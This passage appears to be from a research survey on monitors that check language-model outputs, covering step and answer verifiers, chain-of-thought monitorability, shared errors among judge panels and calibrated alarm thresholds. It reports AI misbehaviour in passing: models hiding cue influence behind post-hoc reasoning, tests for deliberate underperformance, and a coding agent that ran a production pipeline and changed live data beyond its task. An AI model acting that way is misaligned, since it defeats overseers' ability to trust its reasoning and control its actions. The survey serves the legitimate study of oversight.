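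A monitor must also turn the step scores into one verdict. Two common rules take the lowest score or multiply all the scores together. In this example, the monitor flags any solution that scores below 0.5:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps with a wrong multiplication | 0.98, 0.99, 0.15, 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Thirty sound steps | 0.97 each | 0.97 | 0.40 |
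| Ten doubtful steps | 0.60 each | 0.60 | 0.006 |

Both rules catch the wrong multiplication, which the average of the four scores (0.76) would miss. The product is the chance that every step is correct if errors are independent. It shrinks as steps are added, so it flags the thirty sound steps. The minimum doesn't account for the number of steps, so it passes the ten doubtful ones even though at least one is almost certainly wrong.

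### Locating the first error

Most tests of step checkers require the checker to find the first error in a solution, since later steps often build on it. ProcessBench is a widely used test of this kind for mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) criticises ProcessBench for not requiring a verdict on every step. It also criticises PRMBench, another benchmark, for using a language model to insert errors into correct solutions, because such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. *Hard2Verify* instead uses frontier models' own solutions to difficult, mostly open-ended maths questions.

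A general model with a good prompt can do better than a PRM, at least outside mathematics. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, describe a monitor that reads each step as the base model writes it, along with the question and all earlier steps. At the first faulty step, it stops the base model. The prompt describes six kinds of fault:

- misreading the question
- drawing an invalid inference
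- making a calculation error
- repeating the same steps in a loop
- drifting away from the question
- stating a conclusion without the reasoning to support it

The prompt also tells the monitor to ignore tentative remarks such as "maybe X is true" and judge only definite claims.

Wang and colleagues had three PhD students mark the first error in each chain of thought in a test set of 600. Of these chains, 200 contained natural mistakes and 400 came from attacks meant to corrupt or prolong the reasoning. They measured false alarms separately, on correct chains from ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake, which includes logic puzzles as well as arithmetic.

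| Checker | First error located | False alarms, ProcessBench | False alarms, BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheck (regenerates each step and compares) | 33% | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM (trained for maths) | 74% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Prompted monitor (Gemini-3-Flash) | 92% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

The PRM raises few false alarms on the maths problems but many on BIG-Bench Mistake, so an operator shouldn't assume that a maths-trained PRM will work on other subjects. These false-alarm rates are for whole chains, so they don't add up over many steps as the per-claim rates of factuality monitors do.

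Precision still depends on how common errors are. If 2% of chains were faulty and the monitor caught 92% of them, about 48% of its flags would be correct at the lower false-alarm rate and 25% at the higher one. For the PRM, the figures would be about 30% and 4%. These estimates are rough because the recall and false-alarm rates come from different sets of chains.

The prompted monitor was weakest on invalid inferences, locating 77% of them. These steps can read smoothly and be consistent with the surrounding text. The PRM located only 46% of unsupported conclusions because it cannot score a missing step.

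Listing the six categories in the prompt helped some models far more than others. Without the list, Gemini-3-Flash located 59% of first errors instead of 92%, and GPT-5.5 located 73% instead of 90%. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B barely changed, going from 89% to 90%. The test somewhat favours the new monitor, because the annotators used the same definitions as its prompt, which the rival checkers never received.

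Stopping the base model can lower its accuracy when the monitor is wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 85% to 82% with the prompted monitor and to 67% with the PRM. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with the prompted monitor.

The monitor may also use more compute than the base model, because it rereads the chain after each step. If a chain has 20 steps of 100 tokens, the base model writes 2,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 100 + 200 + … + 2,000 = 21,000, plus its instructions each time. Saving the computation for text it has already read would remove much of this extra work. The user need not wait longer, since the monitor and base model run in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured 14% less delay on simple maths problems, which they attribute to the monitor stopping some faulty chains early.

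### Checking the final answer

An answer checker, usually called a verifier, compares the base model's answer with a reference answer. This is difficult because "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same answer, and many formulas that look different are equivalent.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 3,989 university-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the answers, which averaged 4,553 tokens, and experts labelled 45% of them correct. *VerifyBench* uses "recall" for the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, the reverse of the usual meaning for monitors. The table gives results for verifiers that read the full answer and could write up to about 4,000 tokens before their verdict.

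| Verifier | Type | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify (0.5B) | Specialised | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| xVerify (9B) | Specialised | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| general-verify | Specialised | 79.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | General | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | General | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | General | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (32B) | General | 81.9% | 93.5% |

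Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate, while general models accept more of the correct answers and handle unusual wording better. This is true of most of the models, but Qwen3-14B, a general model, matches the best specialist on accuracy and accepts more correct answers. Size doesn't explain its lead over other general models, since the larger Qwen3-32B does worse. A specialist with half a billion parameters comes within about two points of the best accuracy, which may be the most useful result for an operator.

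General models depend more on having enough tokens to reason. When Li and colleagues limited verdicts to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gave no valid verdicts, because they write out their reasoning first. Qwen2.5-7B did give verdicts, accepting 94% of correct answers with an accuracy of 84%. These figures imply that it accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, compared with fewer than a tenth for the 9-billion-parameter xVerify.

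Some of the acceptance figures for xVerify are uncertain. In the test with short verdicts, *VerifyBench* repeats the two figures for the smallest and largest versions but swaps them, which looks like a copying error. Whichever order is correct, the largest version accepted at most 65% of correct answers in mathematics.

Later work has concentrated on difficult cases. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models and removed those that small verifiers agreed on. People labelled many of the remaining answers and catalogued more than 30 common patterns of error. For example, verifiers tend to accept any equivalent formula, even when the question requires the simplest form. The resulting benchmark, VerifierBench, has a third label, "invalid", for cases such as truncated answers or questions with a faulty reference answer. It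 excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

A reference answer may not be enough for models to grade open-ended answers accurately. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models assess 59 analyses of security flaws in computer code. Each juror saw the code, the base model's reasoning and answer, and the reference answer. The jury's verdict of "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect" matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

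The jury was far too lenient, labelling only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses by three base models "incorrect". In one, the base model claimed that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program overrun its memory. All three jurors accepted this, although the functions involved stop reading at those characters. When a stricter prompt required quotations from the code, the jury labelled almost nothing "correct". A second human expert given the same material agreed moderately with the first (0.56, where 0 is chance agreement), while the jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. The sample is small, but the results suggest that verifiers' high scores on questions with short, definite answers don't carry over to technical arguments in prose.

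In live use there is usually no reference answer, because an operator who already had the right dose for every child wouldn't need the base model to calculate it. The closest substitutes are to have a second model solve the problem and compare the answers, or to let several verifiers vote.

### Searching the chain of thought for unwanted behaviour

A monitor for unwanted behaviour is usually a general judge that reads the chain of thought. It needs the raw reasoning, but some commercial services return only a summary of the reasoning or omit it entirely.

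Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning monitors by giving six open models multiple-choice questions in maths, science and ethics, with added cues that the models could use as shortcuts to a wrong answer. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured option A. A good monitor should flag cases in which the cue changed the model's answer and pass those in which it did not.

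Yang and colleagues' main monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, flagged far too many answers. With Qwen3-14B as the base model, it missed an answer changed by a cue in only 2% of all cases, but raised a false alarm on an unchanged answer in 55%. Both figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues estimated them by multiplying overall rates. The monitor often flagged a mention of the cue, even when the base model mentioned it only to reject it.

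Other judges had different biases. Of those that Yang and colleagues compared, GPT-4o-mini flagged the most and GPT-5-nano the least. For each chain of thought on which these two judges disagreed, they paired the report that reached the right verdict with the one that reached the wrong verdict, which gave 7,352 training pairs. They then used direct preference optimization to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prefer the right report.

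They scored monitors by the harmonic mean of $1-m$ and $1-f$, where $m$ is the share of cases that are misses and $f$ the share that are false alarms:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2(1-m)(1-f)}{(1-m)+(1-f)}$$

The trained monitor had the best score on six of the eight kinds of cue, but the same model did nearly as well without training. On cues that gave a user's opinion, for example, training raised its average score across the four datasets only from 81 to 82. On a cue that offered unauthorised access to the answer, training lowered its average from 83 to 69.

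A monitor can score well without flagging anything. If a cue changes 10% of answers, a monitor that never flags has $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0$, for a score of 95%. If the cue changes 66% of answers, as unauthorised access did for one model on the ethics questions, the same monitor scores about 51%. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the monitor flag less, which helps when misbehaviour is rare. The tests also used the same datasets and kinds of cue as the training, so they don't show whether the remedy works on others.

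### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

The main objection to reading the chain of thought is that it may not reflect what the model computed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two ways this can happen without any attempt to deceive. The model may reach an answer immediately and then write a plausible justification. Or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words have little to do with that computation. In both cases, a monitor could approve reasoning that looks sound but did not affect the answer.

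Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation behind the answer. They call a model monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitorability is what matters for safety. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing "2 × 2 = 4", which leaves its written reasoning incomplete, but any competent monitor can still follow it. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

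A monitor can also misjudge evidence that the model's reasoning does contain. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that it was relying on a misleading cue, and the monitor treated this as a reasonable use of the information supplied. Testing only whether the model's reasoning is faithful would not reveal this failure.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures monitorability directly with 13 evaluations. Some add a hint to a question and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Others ask which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a task where the cheating can be confirmed independently. The underlying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduces a metric called g-mean², which in its basic form is

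$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

A model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint's influence, so hint tests need to estimate how many of these answers the hint caused. If a model chooses the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint accounts for about (50 − 20)/50, or 60%, of the hinted answers. The monitor should detect an influence in roughly that share.

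OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Yang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-4B mentioned the cues more often when it wrote more. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, although the smaller model uses more compute.

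Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. The benefit came mostly from the model's chain of thought for the follow-up, not from its answer. Monitorability was still very low on one set of tests, about telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI cautions that the tests may not be realistic enough to predict performance in real use.

These results are evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that written reasoning has nothing to do with behaviour, because reading it helped monitors predict behaviour. But a monitor's success doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues gave models hints from a supposed authority, and their monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. A rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

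Measurements of monitorability can also mislead. In an OpenAI test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later traced this to noise. Each question had 30 samples with a hint and 30 without, and the team had kept every question on which the hint appeared to have an effect. A hint that does nothing will still appear to have an effect about half the time by chance. The team now uses 60% of the samples to choose the questions and 40% to score the monitor. With this split, too few questions qualified late in the run to report a result.

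Chain-of-thought monitorability does appear to have declined in a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. At a medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower in almost every test. The main cause was that Astra wrote less and often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty. When it wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly disappeared.

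The gap remained in two tests. For example, when a patient's opinion was added to a health question, Astra's answers shifted towards that opinion, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason, which is the post-hoc justification that critics warn about. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra more often disclosed in its final answers that it had used the added information.

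According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning remains legible. Their audit found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that the companies' figures are hard to compare because their methods differ.

Missing reasoning currently looks like a bigger problem for operators than false reasoning. An empty chain of thought provides no evidence either way, so an operator should not count it as a pass when a monitor finds nothing suspicious there. The monitor should instead check the answer and any actions the model took.

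### Formal checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is the extreme case of a step checker, since it rejects even invalid inferences that a general judge might overlook. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker is a small program whose own code has been verified, which makes it virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass. It therefore works well with language models, because if a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

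The guarantee covers only what somebody has stated formally. Suppose the formal rule is that a dose in milligrams may not exceed 15 times the child's weight. If the software enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44, the checker will accept a proof that 660 mg is within the limit, which is more than twice the safe dose of 300 mg. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in alphabetical order.

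A rejection is also less informative than an acceptance, because the conclusion of a faulty proof may still be true. A monitor that blocked every answer without an accepted proof would block nearly all ordinary conversation, since few answers about parenting, history or law can be stated formally.

Some systems apply fixed rules to part of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues mention VeryTrace, which translates a chain of thought into a small formal language and checks how each step depends on earlier ones. Another system checks structured reasoning about medical evidence.

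Formal checking has been rare mainly because proofs take so much expert work. Kleppmann predicts that AI will reduce this work enough for formal verification of software to become mainstream, and would trust AI-written code that has a proof more than handwritten code. People would then spend most of their effort on the specification, which is much easier to write than a proof but still takes expertise to get right.

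## Probability theory and experiments on shared errors

Three monitors that each miss 20% of defects will together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% only if all three look for the same defect and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one monitor doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others.

Ethics, factuality and reasoning monitors don't meet the first condition. Suppose the base model writes an answer that is harmless and well reasoned but contains a false claim, and the factuality monitor misses 20% of such answers. The ethics and reasoning monitors would flag it only about as often as they wrongly flag sound answers, say 1% and 5% of the time. The chance that all three pass it is then 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 18.8%, barely below the 20% for the factuality monitor alone.

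Separate monitors therefore let an operator catch more kinds of defects, but they add few extra chances to catch the same defect. Aspect verifiers, which use a separate prompt for each aspect of an answer, have the same limit. An operator who wants redundancy has to run several monitors for the same kind of defect, and the benefit then depends on how independent their errors are.

### False alarms and agreement

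False alarms do add up when monitors have different jobs. If any flag blocks an answer and the errors are independent, the three monitors wrongly block this share of sound answers:

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 8.8\%$$

The total must lie between the largest of the three rates, 5%, and their sum, 9%, so correlation can't make it much worse.

An extra monitor may not be worth its false alarms if the defect it detects is rare. If one answer in 1,000 has faulty reasoning, the reasoning monitor adds as many as 50 false alarms per 1,000 answers and catches, on average, less than one faulty answer.

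Requiring the monitors to agree has the opposite effect, producing fewer false alarms but more misses. The table covers three hypothetical monitors that look for the same defect and err independently, each with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| The system flags an answer if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor flags it | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
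| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single monitor on both measures, which explains the appeal of voting. But if the three monitors separately check ethics, factuality and reasoning, the rule would catch only about 5% of false claims, because the ethics or reasoning monitor would also have to flag the claim by accident.

### Correlated errors and effective votes

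Suppose that three factuality monitors are built on models that learned the same myths in training, and that these myths make up 10% of false claims. All three monitors miss the myths. Each also misses 11% of other false claims, independently of the others, so each misses about 20% of false claims overall. About 10% of false claims get past all three monitors, compared with 0.8% if all their errors were independent. Adding a hundred more monitors of the same kind would not lower this below 10%, because they would miss the myths too.

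Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two monitors. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the defects, and their errors have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the myth example, $r$ is about 0.44, so two monitors both miss 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16 = 11% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

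For larger panels, a common summary is the number of effective votes, which comes from survey statistics. Suppose each of $n$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is then $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The average of $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

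$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.6 |

The number of effective votes can't exceed $1/r$, however many judges an operator adds. The formula measures how much information a panel contains, but doesn't directly predict the accuracy of its majority vote.

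### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

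Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities didn't prevent them. Some students made the same mistake in geometry. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one program tested for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful, though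 less reliable than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

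Most of the faults involved the smallest circle containing three points, which many programs confused with the circle passing through all three. Using different agent software reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent software failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different software.

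Majority votes of three programs still failed less often on average than single programs, 131 times in a million compared with 387. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program total, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Voting easily removes the errors of one bad program, but it couldn't remove errors that several programs shared, so the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

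### Nine judges and 32 judges

LLM judges are much less reliable than these programs, but they also make many of the same mistakes as one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on natural language inference. In most of these tasks, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a grounding check compares a claim with a document. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer for each item. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers.

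| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges' errors on MNLI had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so an operator shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nearly certain.

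Simple remedies did not help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' replies left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Having the judges write out their reasoning made them more alike, lowering the number to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each company gave 1.93 effective votes, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Weighting judges by their past accuracy barely changed the results.

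The test may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Several judges may share a defensible reading that differs from the human majority, and the test counts this as a shared error. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to the panel, since an operator without labelled data wouldn't know which judge is best.

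A much larger panel does no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three inference datasets and found that 32 judges provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32 provided only 1.68 on 1,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, a task close to an ethics monitor's. These figures imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49 on inference and 0.58 on toxicity.

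Where people disagree, an operator may want a panel to show how opinion divides instead of picking one answer. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people who did. On the inference tasks, the 32 judges reproduced the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. On toxicity, they did about as well as the equivalent of one and a half people.

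Choosing judges carefully can somewhat reduce the overlap in their errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that made different mistakes. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while those they replaced ranked in the top six. Even so, the panel's accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Choosing which judges to swap requires labelled examples.

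### Accuracy compared with diversity

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing accurate monitors matters more than choosing monitors that are as different as possible. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. For each pair of models, they measured how often both accepted a false claim, first using the models' written verdicts and then using probes trained to read truth from the models' activations.

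With thresholds set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, pairs of written verdicts jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, while pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. The formula for joint misses shows where the improvement came from. The part expected from independent errors, $p_1p_2$, fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the part due to correlation barely moved, from 4.0 to 3.7. The probes were more accurate but shared their errors about as much as before. (The probes also had an advantage, since Gorbett and colleagues trained them on labelled claims.)

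Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of one type from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both probes accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher across families than within them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is far more useful than checking whether its models come from different companies.

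By the formula, if two monitors each miss 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 10.4% of defects get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces that to 8.8%, while lowering each monitor's miss rate to 15% instead reduces it to 7.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of monitors of the same kind. A probe and a text classifier, which some deployed systems combine, might share fewer errors.

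They also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels. The operator gives both monitors two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both monitors accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The test misses cases where both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, in the median pair of models, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted in their written verdicts were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11%.

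### When a panel is worth paying for

How useful a panel looks depends partly on whether one compares it with an average judge or the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, about ten percentage points above the average model. But four models did better alone, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%.

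Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a plausible wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an operator can't tell which model to believe, and some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Some shared errors also came from the test, which included questions about a document the models had not received. The models were answering questions, not checking answers, but an operator would also have to choose between a panel of judges' verdicts without knowing which was right.

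Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is more favourable to panels. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, had 16 models review 2,904 records of coding sessions. An LLM had inserted a failure into each, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion. The judges scored its severity from 1 to 10, and Apollo compared their scores with reference scores. These are the prices for the judges and panels it recommends:

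| Judge or panel | Price per verdict |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without extra reasoning | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

Averaging scores from different models consistently worked better than asking one model several times. Two cheap models together often beat one expensive model, and adding GPT-5.4 Nano to Gemini 3 Flash costs less than half a cent. The gains are smaller for the strongest models. Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores (1 means an identical order of severity), and the best panel of three reached 0.92 for about twice the price. Sonnet 5 without extra reasoning reached 0.89 for less than a quarter of the panel's price.

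Panels probably do better here because the judges give graded scores and have opposite biases. If one judge is usually two points too harsh and another two points too lenient, their average is about right. Asking the harsh judge again only repeats its bias. Errors cancel less easily in a majority vote on a yes-or-no question.

Averaging can't fix an error that all the judges make in the same direction. In one session, the user asked an agent to fix a bug, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, but the judges whose scores Apollo reports for this case gave it scores from 2 to 7, so no average of those scores could reach 8.

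Apollo also found that judges from the same company tend to share errors. The correlation between their errors was as high as 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though Gemini models showed no such pattern. Larger models also tended to agree more with each other, even across companies, so using better judges may not make a panel more diverse.

The study's main weakness is that several LLMs produced the reference scores through multiple rounds of review. Apollo's staff agreed with these scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, but a panel may score well partly because it resembles the process that produced the reference scores. Apollo also picked the best panels using the same data on which it scored them, which makes them look somewhat better than they would on new sessions.

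### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm limit

None of these studies guarantees a limit on a monitor's false alarm rate in use. An operator who finds a threshold with 5% false alarms on a test set may get more on new traffic, because the test set happened to produce unusually few. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple correction based on conformal risk control, a statistical method for limiting the average rate of an error. The paper's monitor is known as CRC Monitor.

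A separate model scores the base model's output after each step, with higher scores meaning safer. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. To set it, the operator collects $n$ sound outputs and counts the number $k$ that would set off a false alarm at each possible threshold. A threshold is acceptable for a false-alarm limit $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

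The operator then uses the highest acceptable threshold, since that catches the most unsafe outputs. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next, unseen output as a false alarm. With 199 sound outputs and a limit of 5%, at most 9 may set off an alarm. No threshold can meet that limit with fewer than 19 sound outputs.

The guarantee applies on average. If many operators each calibrated a monitor on their own sample, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, but some operators' rates would be higher. A stricter version keeps the rate within that limit for a chosen share of samples, such as 95%, but it needs more data and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

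This method also handles the build-up of false alarms over the claims or steps of a long answer. CRC Monitor counts each whole output once, regardless of its number of steps, so its limit holds however errors at different steps are related. Operators can also add the limits of separate monitors. If they calibrate three monitors on fully sound answers with limits of 1%, 1% and 3%, blocking an answer when any monitor flags it produces at most 5% false alarms on average, even if the monitors are correlated.

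Schirmer and colleagues tested the same rule on faulty mathematics and harmful text. For mathematics, a process reward model scored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, a small older model that solved 26%. For harmful text, a Llama Guard model scored conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. A small Qwen model, fine-tuned for the task, scored answers from the FineHarm dataset.

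They compared CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complex method that uses the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results at a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how much of the output the base model had produced when the alarm came.

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
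|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful text, red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple rule does about as well as the complex one except on red teaming, where Llama Guard's scores were less informative. Its earlier alarms there may be partly an artefact. The average includes only the harmful outputs each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious cases will tend to look fast.

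The quality of the scores matters more than the rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with Mistral's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions the monitor caught at a 30% limit fell from more than 90% to about half. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors ranked cases well but still failed to give useful alerts at low false-alarm rates.

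A limit on false alarms also doesn't determine what share of alarms are correct. At the 20% limit, about 92% of the alarms for Mistral would be correct, because most of its solutions are wrong. For Haiku, which is much more accurate, only about 29% would be correct.

The same method can instead limit the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses, if the operator calibrates it on labelled unsafe outputs. With a single monitor, however, a low limit on misses usually means many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues found this especially with Haiku.

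Both guarantees hold only if the calibration examples resemble the live traffic and have correct labels. A new kind of jailbreak or a change in what users ask about can invalidate the guarantees. An operator would need fresh labelled examples whenever the traffic, the base model or the monitor changes.

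## Controlled comparisons of separate checks with a single reviewer

If three monitors catch more defects than a single reviewer, the reason could be their separate prompts, models or training. These changes require very different amounts of work. An operator can write three prompts in an afternoon, but training a monitor can take more than a million labelled examples, as it did for Qwen3Guard.

The most useful trial would compare three monitors, one each for ethics, factuality and reasoning, with a single strong reviewer on the same answers, at the same false-alarm rate and the same total cost. Equal cost matters because a reviewer that costs a third as much as the three monitors combined could check every answer three times. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions, but several come close to isolating one difference between the two designs.

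### One prompt or several

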